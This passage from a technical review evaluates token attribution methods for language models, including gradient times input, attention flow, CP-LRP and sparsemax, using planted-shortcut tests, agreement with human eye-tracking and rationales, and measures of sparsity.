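To make a synthetic example, they took a real text, inserted the special tokens at random positions and set the label according to the shortcut, whatever the text said. These examples enlarged each training set by 20%. For the two shortcuts that need a pair of tokens, they also put single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the model couldn't rely on one token alone.

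A model might still ignore a planted clue. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* of a timestamp that appears only on X-rays from a cancer centre. A classifier could use the timestamp or diagnose the cancer from the rest of the image, and in the second case a correct explanation would leave the timestamp out. They recommend changing labels at random before adding the clue. If each binary label stays the same with probability r and flips otherwise, a model that ignores the clue has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r. Any model that reliably does better must be using the clue.

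Bastings and colleagues checked for this by testing their models on texts that all contained a shortcut. Models trained with the shortcuts got at least 99.7% right, while models trained on the original data got 50%, so the other words didn't help predict these labels. The results were very similar on test texts in which the shortcut always contradicted the original label.

They then measured how many of the planted tokens each method put at the top of its ranking, counting the top one or two according to the size of the shortcut. The table gives the results for SST-2, the short film reviews, on BERT and on a bidirectional LSTM:

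| | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
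| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

(Integrated gradients started from mask symbols on BERT and unknown-word symbols on the LSTM.)

Gradient times input found the single token every time on the LSTM but less than a third of the time on BERT. Across all three datasets, its precision on BERT was between 0.29 and 0.59, compared with 0.87 to 1.00 for the gradient norm. On the LSTM, the gradient norm usually found only one token of a pair.

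Unlike gradient times input, the gradient norm leaves out the embedding and doesn't let positive and negative entries cancel. The mean of the gradient also leaves out the embedding but allows cancellation, and on BERT it did about as badly as gradient times input. Avoiding cancellation therefore seems to matter more than leaving out the embedding. A planted token with a large score of unpredictable sign would rank first about half the time and last about half the time, which is roughly what happened with the mean.

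Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once and did not test attention scores, CP-LRP or AttnLRP. Atanasova and colleagues had also found that a norm worked better than a mean, but they computed both after multiplying the gradient by the embedding, which Bastings and colleagues did not try.

### Why gradient times input did better on small classifiers

These results are hard to reconcile with the removal tests by Ali and colleagues, where gradient times input clearly outperformed attention on most of the small classifiers. The difference could come from the measure, the task, the depth of the network or its normalization.

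Removal tests and pointing tests measure different things. A film review usually contains several words that support its label, so a roughly correct ranking does well in a removal test, while a pointing test requires the one right token to rank near the top. But gradient times input did well on the LSTM in the planted-shortcut tests, which used the same pointing measure and the same shortcuts as for BERT. The measure therefore can't explain the gap between the two models, and some of the problem must come from the Transformer.

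How well gradient times input works also depends on the task, at least when it is used to score a model's internal parts. Arora and colleagues scored attention heads and feed-forward networks, then measured how well the highest-scoring parts preserved the model's behaviour. Gradient times input almost matched AttnLRP on one set of agreement sentences (1.21 against 1.23) but did far worse on addition (0.14 against 1.19), so a good result on one task is weak evidence that the method will do well on another.

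Depth alone does not explain the agreement results well. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and GPT-2 small has 12, yet gradient times input did slightly better on the larger model. It did worse on BERT-large than on BERT-base, and about equally on the two Llama models. Perhaps added depth lowers the scores mostly within the first dozen layers, after which they can't get much worse.

Normalization is the strongest candidate. CP-LRP and AttnLRP treat the attention weights quite differently, but both hold the normalization factors constant, and both did far better than gradient times input on all six models. (Both also correct the activation functions, so normalization may not deserve all the credit.)

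There is also a specific reason to expect trouble in GPT-2 and Llama, where normalization makes the token scores add up to minus the relevance of everything the layers added, as shown earlier. These models normalize each token's vector separately, so the same is true of each token's own score:

R(xᵢ) = −Σₗ R(aᵢₗ)

where aᵢₗ is what layer l added at the token's position. The score of "keys" is thus minus the relevance of everything that the layers added at "keys". If they add information that supports the plural verb, the score goes down. This could explain why the right name ranked below chance in the sentence about Tom and Anna.

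This doesn't explain every result. The two-layer image network of Ali and colleagues seemed to have the same problem with its totals, yet gradient times input ranked the image patches well. On Llama 3, even the gradient norm performed close to chance, although it doesn't multiply by the embedding.

The poor results on BERT may come from scoring the embeddings before their first normalization, which makes every score almost zero. In the planted-shortcut tests, integrated gradients starting from zero had exactly the same precision on BERT as gradient times input for all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. This would make sense if the path ran through the unnormalized embeddings, because the model would then be in practically the same state at every step. If so, much of the failure on BERT comes from where the gradient was taken, and the order of the scores means little.

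### Tests that include attention scores

Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, tested attention weights alongside gradients on six larger models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt contained ten or more worked examples of a rule, followed by a question. In one task, most examples turn two letters into four, which fits both "add two" and "double". One example turns three letters into five, which fits only "add two", so a good attribution should give it a high score.

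They added up the token scores within each example and checked whether the decisive example ranked first or second. With ten examples, a random ranking would succeed 20% of the time. Removing each example in turn worked best, as expected in a task built around a single indispensable example. The gradient norm usually came next, ahead of gradient times input and integrated gradients, while attention weights generally did badly. No method worked well on the three tasks that used English sentences or phrases. Gradient-based methods also tended to do worse on the larger models, so results from small classifiers may not hold for them.

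Accuracy fell further when a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model reasoned in writing before it answered. The gradient norm placed the decisive example in the top two 38% of the time, while removal did so only 17% of the time. Removal also gave 82% of its score to the model's own reasoning, so the examples may have influenced the answer indirectly, through that reasoning.

Attention rollout came last of ten methods on all four models in a test by Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. They put a passage from a story before a science passage that contained the answer to a question. Their measure is the score given to the relevant words of the science passage minus the score given to the story, so a negative result means that the story scored higher. Rollout's results were between −0.39 and −0.52. Integrated gradients also had negative results,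 between −0.28 and −0.41.

This test deserves some caution. The scores for each text are supposed to add up to 1, so the difference should not exceed 1, but Pramanik and colleagues report 5.10 for their own method. Two GPT models marked the relevant words, rather than people or a rule. The story also always came first, which put rollout at a disadvantage because rollout favours early tokens in models that process text from left to right. Swapping the passages would have shown how much of rollout's poor result came from their order.

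Both studies combined the attention heads by a fixed rule. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) suggests why that could hide a shortcut. It found that shortcuts in a text change both the attention patterns of particular heads and what those heads add to the logits. Its method first identifies these heads, then scores each token by combining the attention the token receives with what the head would pass on from it. Like AT2, this method uses attention only after other evidence has shown which heads matter.

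### When the model has another route to the answer

A known answer is right only if the model depends on it. In "Many people have", both "many" and "people" show that the verb should be plural, so a model could use either. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two sets of sentences for this reason. The Wikipedia sentences of Arras and colleagues must contain similar clues, such as "these" or "both", and BERT can also use words after the verb, such as "their". A method that correctly reported the model's use of "these" would get a lower score.

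*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) replaced Gemma's early-layer activations at the subject with those from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number. The predicted verb changed to match, so the model does use the subject to choose the verb. By the middle layers, however, "that" and the verb after it also carried information from the subject. A head that attends to "that" in a later layer may therefore be reading the subject's number there, in which case raw attention scores would attribute the prediction to the wrong word.

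The problem is more serious if the model needs no evidence from the text. Ye and colleagues removed the decisive example and asked Gemma-2-2B the same questions. In a task where the rule was either "copy the letter in a fixed position" or "copy the odd one out", it still got 98% right when the first rule was correct, but only 0.5% when the second was. The model evidently defaulted to the first rule unless something in the prompt contradicted it, so it didn't need the decisive example on the half of the questions where that rule was correct.

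This probably accounts for most of the removal method's errors on this task. If the method always found the example when it mattered and guessed otherwise, it would succeed 60% of the time, and it actually succeeded 58% of the time. On the adding and doubling task, where the model had no such strong default, the rate was 93%. A method can therefore score well below 100% and still be faithful. Comparisons between methods are less affected, because all the methods are tested on the same model and prompts, but they can still favour a method that points to the expected example when the model didn't use it.

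## Comparisons with human gaze and human rationales

Tests with grammar rules or planted clues assume that the model uses the evidence the researchers have in mind. Other researchers instead check whether an attribution highlights the same words that human readers do. They identify those words by asking people to mark them or by recording people's eye movements.

### Marked words and reading times

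A rationale is the set of words that an annotator marks as the reason for an answer, usually after learning the answer. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) gave annotators short biographies along with each person's occupation and asked which words explained it. They marked eight words on average. Eberle and colleagues call such rationales a "filtered aftermath of human reasoning" because rationales show how people justify a decision rather than how they reach it.

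Eye trackers collect gaze data while people read. They record fixations, the short pauses in which the eyes take in a word. A word's total reading time is the total duration of all fixations on it, including those from later returns. Each word's share of the reading time for the whole text can serve as its importance score.

Reading time spreads over most of a text, because people have to read the unimportant words too. In the 2022 study by Brandl and colleagues, the distribution of reading time had an entropy of about 3.4 bits, or roughly 11 effective tokens out of a possible 17.

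Human gaze and human rationales agree only modestly. For film reviews from SST-2, Eberle and colleagues selected the words with the longest reading times, taking the same number of words as the annotators had marked. Cohen's kappa between the two selections was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles* (2022) compared gaze with human annotations and with integrated gradients. In these comparisons, the words selected by both methods made up 26% to 31% of the words selected by either. Two random selections, each containing half the words in a text, would share about 33%, so this overlap may be no better than chance.

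Agreement with human gaze or human rationales measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg gave general reasons for keeping human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. Another reason is that the reading times and marked words for a text are the same whichever model is being explained, while faithful scores must differ between models that rely on different words.

### Gaze in ordinary reading

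In 2021, Hollenstein and Beinborn found that gradient-based scores followed English readers' fixation times closely, while attention weights followed them only weakly. Morger, Brandl and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance*, extended the comparison to Dutch, German and Russian. The number of readers ranged from 14, who read a whole novel in English, to 103, who read single sentences in Russian.

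Morger and colleagues used the same gradient score as Hollenstein and Beinborn. They masked a word and scored each input token by the norm of the gradient of the correct word's logit, so these results are not about gradient times input.

The best rank correlations with reading time were about 0.8 for German but only about 0.5 for Russian and for the novel in English and Dutch. With BERT models trained on a single language, first-layer attention and attention flow generally did about as well as the gradient norm, while last-layer attention did worse. The earlier weak result for attention therefore seems to depend on the layer. Brandl and colleagues (2022) found a similar gap between attention flow and last-layer attention when people read with a task in mind.

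But much of this agreement may come from word length. People spend longer on long words, and in German, length alone had a correlation of 0.85 with reading time, slightly higher than any of the importance scores had.

BERT splits many long or rare words into pieces. Morger and colleagues added up the pieces' scores, which tends to give such words higher totals whether or not the model relied on them. Taking the highest score among the pieces, as Eberle and colleagues did, would reduce this effect.

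The ranking of the methods also depends on the statistic. Morger and colleagues computed the correlations within each sentence, then pooled the words from all sentences and used regression to predict reading times. In the regressions, the gradient norm explained the least variation and the attention scores explained much more. Even last-layer attention explained 51% of the variation in Dutch reading times.

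Morger and colleagues suggest that the gradient norm has a less linear relation to reading time. Sentence length may also be responsible. In a shorter sentence, each word gets a larger share of the reading time on average, and also a larger attention weight, because attention weights have a fixed total.

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the gaze of 24 people as they read and compared pairs of chatbot answers. BERT's attention matched their gaze best in the first layer, while attention in the newer Llama and Mistral models matched it poorly in the early layers and best in the middle and upper layers. Overall, attention in BERT-type models matched gaze more closely, and Llama 3 matched it less closely than Llama 2.

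Lopez-Cardona and colleagues suspect that BERT-type models do better because they use context on both sides of a word, as human readers can. The scoring may also contribute, because each word's score was the total attention it received from the rest of the text, and in a left-to-right model, late words can receive attention from only a few positions. The study tested no gradient-based scores, so it can't show whether they would match these readers better.

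### Answering questions in front of a webcam

In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) compared attention and gradient scores with human gaze and human rationales on the same texts. Rationales are slow to collect, and laboratory eye tracking is at least as expensive, so they wanted to know whether ordinary webcam recordings could replace the annotations.

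The participants saw a question, then looked for the answer in a short passage while the webcam tracked their eyes. The rationale was the answer itself, as marked by earlier annotators:

| | English | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 126 | 51 | 19 |
| Texts | 71 | 42 | 25 |
| Average tokens per text | 97 | 96 | 80 |
| Average tokens per answer | 2.6 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

Brandl and colleagues fine-tuned four multilingual Transformers (mBERT, the smaller distil-mBERT, XLM-R and the deeper XLM-R-large) to answer the questions. They explained the answers with first-layer attention, last-layer attention, rollout, gradient times input and CP-LRP.

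The first test measured how well each set of scores picked out the answer, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen answer token has a higher score than a randomly chosen token from the rest of the text. A perfect method gets 1, and random scores get 0.5.

| | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| CP-LRP | about 0.67 to 0.96 |
| Attention scores, including rollout | mostly below 0.65 |
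| Human gaze | 0.59 to 0.73 |

An English text of average length has about 94 tokens outside the answer. At a score of 0.96, about four of these tokens rank above an answer token on average, but at 0.67 about 31 do. Scores that look good can therefore come from explanations that few readers would find convincing. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) also compares attributions with human rationales, but mainly uses a measure based on precision and recall because rationales contain so few tokens.

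CP-LRP's lead over attention may partly come from the task. These models answer by choosing a start and an end position in the text. The explained outputs were probably the logits of those positions. If so, the gradient-based methods started from the answer's location, and the residual connections could carry relevance straight back to the tokens there. Brandl and colleagues also excluded texts where the model's answer overlapped too little with the correct one. A high score may therefore show little more than which answer the model chose. Averaged attention weights do not depend on the chosen answer in this way.

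Gaze was a noisy indicator of where the answer was, partly because of the equipment. In a controlled session with ten people, the tracking software's accuracy averaged 54% for those without glasses and 20% for those with them. When 19 unpaid volunteers repeated part of the English experiment, the median area under the curve rose to between 0.77 and 0.81. Reading habits probably mattered too. Answers near the start of a text were easier to identify from gaze than later ones, perhaps because participants stopped reading once they had found the answer.

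Brandl and colleagues then ranked the five explanation methods by how well they matched the rationales, and again by how well they matched gaze. The two rankings were significantly correlated in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and language, with coefficients from 0.52 to 0.97. At the lower end of that range, the rankings can still disagree considerably. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, the best of five methods in one ranking can be third in the other.

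Gradient-based methods usually matched human rationales better than attention did. First-layer attention did better at matching gaze, as one might expect from the studies of ordinary reading. The exception was XLM-R-large, where first-layer attention tended to rank first on both. All the methods also tended to match people less well on this model. It is the deepest of the four, but one model isn't enough to tell whether depth is the cause.

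These results suggest that webcam gaze can give a rough ranking of methods where nobody has collected rationales. Brandl and colleagues do not think it can fully replace good annotations yet.

In Spanish and German, participants were more often wrong on texts where their gaze had higher entropy, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.49 between entropy and accuracy. Brandl and colleagues call these high-entropy reading patterns "more sparse", which could mislead readers. The term reverses the definition given earlier, because participants with these patterns spread their reading time over more of the text.

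### Why a nurse and not a physician?

People often explain a decision by contrasting it with an alternative, such as why someone is a nurse rather than a physician. Some researchers therefore expect contrastive explanations of models to be closer to human ones. The explained output is then a difference between two logits, as in the grammar tests:

f = y(nurse) − y(physician)

Eberle and colleagues tested this expectation with RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, each in three sizes, using gradient times input, the gradient norm and CP-LRP. They collected rationales for both kinds of question on 100 biographies of medical workers, with three annotators per biography for each kind.

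People marked an average of four words when they had to rule out an alternative, compared with eight when they didn't. The average entropy of the rationales fell from 1.72 to 1.14. If these figures use natural logarithms, which would fit the word counts, the effective number of words fell from about 5.6 to 3.1. In one surgeon's biography, annotators marked "medical degree" for the plain question but not for the contrastive one, presumably because physicians have medical degrees too.

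Contrastive and ordinary CP-LRP scores usually matched both kinds of human rationale about equally well, with differences of at most 0.06 across all occupations. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively by default.

The models' contrastive and ordinary explanations also differed less than one might expect. On the biographies, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.88 for the base version of RoBERTa and 0.74 for GPT-2. It was only 0.48 for T5, which generates its answer as text, so the choice between contrastive and ordinary explanations may matter more for generative models. In two-class sentiment tasks, the correlation was above 0.99, because there is only one alternative to contrast with.

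The study reports agreement with human rationales only for CP-LRP, so it doesn't show which method is the most human-like. On SST-2, CP-LRP scores for RoBERTa had a kappa of 0.46 with human rationales and 0.26 with gaze. People also disagree with each other, which limits how high these kappas can go. Kappa between the two sets of human rationales was 0.73 for dentists, whose biographies usually contain obvious words such as "dental", but about 0.4 for physicians.

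The biographies also show why lower agreement can be a good sign. No annotator marked a gendered word, but such words were among the five highest-scoring tokens in many model explanations, especially for nurses and surgeons. In the dataset, 91% of nurses are women and 85% of surgeons are men, so a model can use "she" as evidence for "nurse". CP-LRP found the most gendered words in GPT-2, and Eberle and colleagues suggest this may be one reason that model agrees less with people. If GPT-2 does rely on gender, a method that left these words out would look more plausible but be less faithful.

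### Rationales and larger language models

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, compared attention directly with gradients on three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They reused the medical biographies and added natural language inference and fact-checking. Each method selected as many words as the annotators had marked, so the F1 score is in effect the percentage of marked words that the method found. The table gives the results after fine-tuning:

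| | Mistral, inference | Llama 2, inference | Llama 3, inference | Mistral, biographies | Llama 2, biographies | Llama 3, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 42.1 | 32.9 | 28.6 | 38.3 | 32.3 | 29.6 |
| Gradient norm | 49.7 | 46.6 | 44.6 | 46.9 | 34.1 | 41.7 |
| Gradient times input | 42.7 | 46.4 | 49.2 | 45.4 | 35.4 | 46.7 |
| Random words | 26.5 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 |

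Both gradient methods scored higher than attention in every column, though sometimes only slightly. On fact-checking, no method did much better than random words, which scored 33.9.

Gradient times input does surprisingly well here, given its poor results on Llama 3 in the grammar tests. This may be because Fayyaz and colleagues combined the products of embedding and gradient with a norm instead of summing them, which would avoid cancellation. The close match between the two gradient methods on Llama 2 would fit this explanation.

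The scores also depend on the model as much as on the method. Fine-tuning Llama 2 raised the score for gradient times input from 35.4 to 46.4 on the inference task. The model may have learned to rely on the words that people consider relevant.

Asking a model which words are important can produce even more human-like answers. Fine-tuned Llama 3 scored 59.8 on the biographies this way, compared with 46.7 for gradient times input, but the words it names may not be the ones it used.

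Mistral's results before fine-tuning show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. On the inference task, its gradient norm scored 46.5 against the human rationales, well above the 26.5 for random words. But when Fayyaz and colleagues masked every word of the input sentences, none of Mistral's predicted labels changed, so the model would have chosen the same labels without the highlighted words. The two results don't concern quite the same output, because the gradient scores explained the correct label, not the predicted one.

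## Whether sparse, faithful and human-like explanations coincide

A human-like explanation can be unfaithful, as Mistral's results before fine-tuning showed. Sparsity might be a better sign of faithfulness, because if a model relies on only a few words, an attribution spread over the whole sentence must be partly noise. In 2022, Brandl and colleagues compared sparsity, agreement with human gaze and usefulness to a model on the same sentences. They concluded that sparser scores tend to be more faithful, but the scores that best matched human gaze were among the least sparse.

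### Gaze during two reading tasks

The gaze data came from ZuCo, a public collection of eye-tracking recordings from 12 native English speakers. The participants read 400 sentences from film reviews to judge their sentiment, and 407 sentences from Wikipedia to identify relations, such as between a person and an employer. They also read 300 Wikipedia sentences with no particular task. Brandl and colleagues averaged each word's total reading time over the participants.

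They compared these times with attention flow and last-layer attention averaged over heads, both taken from BERT, RoBERTa and T5. They also trained two small networks from scratch, one convolutional and one with self-attention, and explained both with LRP. Two further sets of scores involved no neural network. One was each word's rarity in a large collection of British English, since people look longer at rare words. The other came from the E-Z Reader, a cognitive science model that simulates eye movements using a word's predictability and several rules of thumb.

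The table gives rank correlations with human reading time, averaged over sentences:

| | Sentiment | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, attention flow | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa, attention flow | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| T5, attention flow | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| BERT, last-layer attention | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, LRP | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Small self-attention network, LRP | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Small self-attention network, raw attention | 0.54 | 0.61 |
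| Word rarity | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| E-Z Reader | 0.67 | 0.56 |

BERT's attention flow matched human gaze far better than its last-layer attention did. The gap was just as wide on 48 Wikipedia sentences that people read both with and without the relation task. Both before and after fine-tuning, flow correlated with the two sets of reading times at 0.61 to 0.69, compared with 0.12 to 0.23 for last-layer attention. The two sets of reading times correlated at 0.72 with each other, so flow came close to the best result one could expect.

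Brandl and colleagues take this as evidence that one has to trace attention through the layers. But when they computed flow from BERT's first layer alone, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.60, almost the same as for all 12 layers. Attention seems to resemble human gaze in early layers but not in late ones, which fits the good results for first-layer attention in the studies of ordinary reading.

The agreement also seems to have little to do with the task. Fine-tuning BERT to classify sentiment or relations did not significantly change how well its flow matched gaze, although an explanation of a prediction ought to change when the model learns to make it. On film reviews, word rarity matched gaze as well as flow did, even though it is measured without reference to sentiment. Within a single part of speech, flow correlated only weakly with gaze on the film reviews, at 0.16 for nouns, 0.16 for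 verbs and 0.12 for proper nouns. Most of the overall agreement may therefore come from telling nouns and verbs apart from words like "the" and "of".

### How many words the scores cover

Brandl and colleagues also computed the entropy of each set of scores, using samples with the same mix of sentence lengths for both tasks. These are the averages for sentiment reading:

| | Entropy in bits | Effective number of tokens |
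|---|---|---|
| Perfectly even scores | 4.09 | 17.0 |
| RoBERTa and T5, attention flow | 3.61 | 12.2 |
| BERT, attention flow | 3.57 | 11.9 |
| Human gaze | 3.44 | 10.9 |
| E-Z Reader | 3.44 | 10.9 |
| Convolutional network, LRP | 2.93 | 7.6 |
| BERT, last-layer attention | 2.37 | 5.2 |
| Small self-attention network, LRP | 2.16 | 4.5 |

On the relation task, human gaze covered 10.4 effective tokens and the small self-attention network's LRP scores covered 3.5.

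The scores that matched gaze well were all spread out, as gaze itself is. Rationales, another kind of human importance score, can be much shorter. For example, annotators marked an average of four to eight words in a biography. An attribution with most of its score on four words could match such a rationale very well and still match gaze badly. Sparse explanations therefore conflict with gaze specifically, and the conflict might disappear if rationales were the standard for human-like explanations.

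### Sparse scores and useful words

Brandl and colleagues tested the scores by feeding words to a fine-tuned BERT in order of importance and tracking the probability of the correct label. The LRP scores of the two small networks worked best on both tasks. On the relation task, human gaze came next, ahead of every Transformer's attention flow. On the sentiment task, gaze did about as well as the E-Z Reader. Ordering words by how common they are did worse than ordering them randomly.

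Brandl and colleagues suggest that sparsity might explain the two small networks' advantage, since these networks also had sparser scores than gaze or flow. There are several reasons to doubt this.

The test uses only how the scores rank the words, and entropy can change without changing that ranking. Shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have an effective number of 3.6. If we square them and rescale them to sum to one, the effective number falls to 2.9, but the words go into BERT in the same order and produce the same curve. Higher powers would bring the effective number as close to one as we like. Sparsity alone therefore can't have produced the result, though a network that relies heavily on a few words might have scores that are sparse and also rank those words well.

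The models and methods also differed. The small networks were trained only on the task at hand, and their LRP scores explained the output of that task, whereas flow is not tied to a chosen output. On film reviews, the convolutional network's scores ranked adjectives first more often, while the other scores tended to rank nouns first. Adjectives such as "moving" usually indicate sentiment better than nouns such as "film", so this difference alone could explain much of the network's lead. On relations, gaze beat flow although their entropies were similar (3.38 bits for gaze and 3.54 to 3.63 for flow).

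A more basic problem is that most of the scores did not come from BERT. When BERT receives words in an order taken from a convolutional network, this tests whether those words help BERT, not whether the scores are faithful to the convolutional network. Ordering words by gaze also tests only whether they help BERT, because gaze does not come from a model. Of the flow scores, only those from the fine-tuned BERT described the model under test.

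BERT's last-layer attention is a better check because it comes from the same model as flow and is much sparser, with 5.2 effective tokens rather than 11.9. If low entropy made scores more faithful, last-layer attention should clearly beat flow. The two did almost equally well in the removal tests that Ali and colleagues ran on SST-2. That study used a different Transformer and did not report entropies, so the comparison is indirect, but it does not support the idea that sparser scores are more faithful.

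Brandl and colleagues describe the strategies of people and pretrained models as "suboptimal" because they are less sparse. This seems unfair to people, who have to read the unimportant words too. Sparse scores can also come from a poor model. On relations, the small self-attention network had the sparsest scores but only 67.5% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for the convolutional network and 78.3% for BERT-base. Brandl and colleagues suspect that its sparse scores come from overconfidence. If so, the scores may still be faithful to a network that uses too little of the sentence.

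### Training attention to be sparse

Squaring the scores makes an explanation look simpler without changing the model. A more ambitious approach is to train a model to attend to only a few tokens, in the hope that its attention weights will then show which words matter.

Softmax can't do this because it never gives a token a weight of exactly zero. Meister and colleagues replaced it with sparsemax, which chooses the attention weights p that lie closest to the matching scores z:

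sparsemax(z) = the p that minimizes ‖p − z‖², where no weight is negative and the weights sum to one

Sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every matching score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the results sum to one. For the film review, suppose the matching scores are 0.1 for "slow", −0.5 for "but", 0.8 for "deeply" and 1.0 for "moving". Softmax gives weights of 0.17, 0.09, 0.33 and 0.41. Sparsemax subtracts 0.4 and gives 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.6, which reduces the effective number of tokens from 3.5 to 2.0.

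Meister and colleagues trained BiLSTMs and two-layer Transformers with each function, then compared the attention weights with two sets of gradient norms, one for the input words and one for the internal vectors that the attention layer averages. The table gives Kendall's τ:

| | Input words, softmax | Input words, sparsemax | Internal vectors, softmax | Internal vectors, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
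| BiLSTM, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, newsgroup posts | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, newsgroup posts | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

With sparsemax, the attention weights usually became a better guide to the importance of the internal vectors. In the BiLSTM this is partly automatic, because a vector with zero weight cannot affect the answer. The weights became a better guide to the importance of the input words only in the BiLSTM on SST, and they became a worse one in the Transformers on all three datasets. When leave-one-out was used to measure the importance of the input words, some correlations rose and others fell, by at most 0.09.

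The likely reason is that each internal vector still mixed information from many input words. The measure of how evenly the input words influence each vector, where 1 means equally, fell only from 0.73 to 0.63 in the Transformer on SST, and changed less in the other five cases. If the model attends to only two vectors but each draws on the whole review, the two nonzero weights don't identify two important words.

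Meister and colleagues go further and suggest that sparsity may make attention a worse explanation. As they made attention sparser on IMDb, using an adjustable version of sparsemax, it agreed less and less with the input scores. Some of this decline probably comes from the statistic, Kendall's τ, which can't reach 1 when one list has many ties and the other has none. Sparse attention has many ties because many of its weights are exactly zero. If 90% of the weights are zero, the version of τ used in this study can't exceed about 0.44, even if the nonzero weights all fall on the most important words and rank them correctly.

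They also suggest that sparse attention encourages more mixing, but their measure of mixing fell slightly in five of the six comparisons. They claim that the influence of the input words becomes more even as attention becomes sparser, but the correlations they report are negative, which would mean that the influence becomes more concentrated. Even so, the influence remained widely spread at every setting, so the main conclusion that sparse attention did not reveal a small set of decisive words in these networks still holds.

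Treviso and Martins (2020) were more optimistic in *The Explanation Game*. They treated the words with nonzero attention as the explanation, reasoning that people explaining an event select the causes they consider most relevant instead of listing them all. Meister and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity made explanations more useful by Treviso and Martins's measure. The two findings are compatible, because a short selection of words can help someone follow a decision even if the weights on those words don't reflect how much each one influenced the model.

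Recent work makes attention sparse throughout a language model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start from a trained model and add a gate to every connection between two tokens in every head. The gate between tokens i and j is open with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), where q and k are the query and key and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A closed gate blocks the connection completely. Further training then reduces the expected number of open gates for as long as the model's prediction error stays below a set limit:

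minimize Σₗ E[open gates in layer l], subject to prediction error ≤ τ

After this training, GPT-2 used only 0.22% of its attention connections, and the open model OLMo-7B used 0.44%. Prediction error rose only slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo-7B. At this level, a head in GPT-2 makes far fewer than one connection per token on average, so it does nothing for most tokens. Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of components that accounted for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer on simple tasks, such as copying a string of letters. The sparse models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections between components.

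*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, reports that this kind of training makes attention patterns interpretable, with the drawback that it requires fine-tuning an already trained model. The training should also help with token importance scores. The main obstacle in the networks that Meister and colleagues studied was that many words mix into each vector, and closing most connections greatly reduces this mixing. But finding a smaller circuit is not the same as ranking input words correctly, so researchers would still have to check the rankings with removal tests.

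A good explanation of the sparse model would not necessarily explain the original. Draye and colleagues train the sparse model to give predictions similar to the original's, but two networks can give nearly the same predictions with very different attention weights, as the adversarial models of 2019 showed.

### Entropy in a chemistry model

If sparse scores reflect what a model has learned, their entropy should change when that learning is undone. *Using test-time augmentation to investigate explainable AI* (Hartog, Krüger and colleagues, 2024) tested this on small Transformers that predict whether a chemical causes mutations. The models take molecules as text, in a notation that writes carbon dioxide as "O=C=O".

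Six of the eight explanation methods in the study had similarly high entropy: last-layer attention, rollout, integrated gradients, an estimate of Shapley values, and two methods that multiply gradients by attention weights or by the layers' outputs. Entropy was clearly lower for the gradient with respect to the last layer's attention weights, without the weights themselves, and for AttCAT, which multiplies attention weights, layer outputs and their gradients. The study did not include gradient times input, so it doesn't directly compare the two families, but it gives no sign that attention scores are generally sparser than gradient scores or the reverse.

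Hartog and colleagues also measured what share of each attribution fell on structural alerts, groups of atoms that experts associate with mutations. The share was largest for integrated gradients, the Shapley estimate and gradient-weighted attention, at about 20% on average, and smallest for the two methods with the lowest entropy. This may not be further evidence that sparse and human-like explanations diverge, because both the low entropy and the small shares could come from how the study calculated the shares. Hartog and colleagues divided each score by the total for the whole string, including the markers at its ends and the padding that makes all strings equally long, but then computed entropy over the atoms alone. Two atoms with shares of 0.5 each have an entropy of 1 bit, while two atoms with shares of 0.01 each have only 0.13 bits, although the scores are just as even. A method that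 put most of its score on padding would therefore seem sparse and would also give little to the structural alerts.

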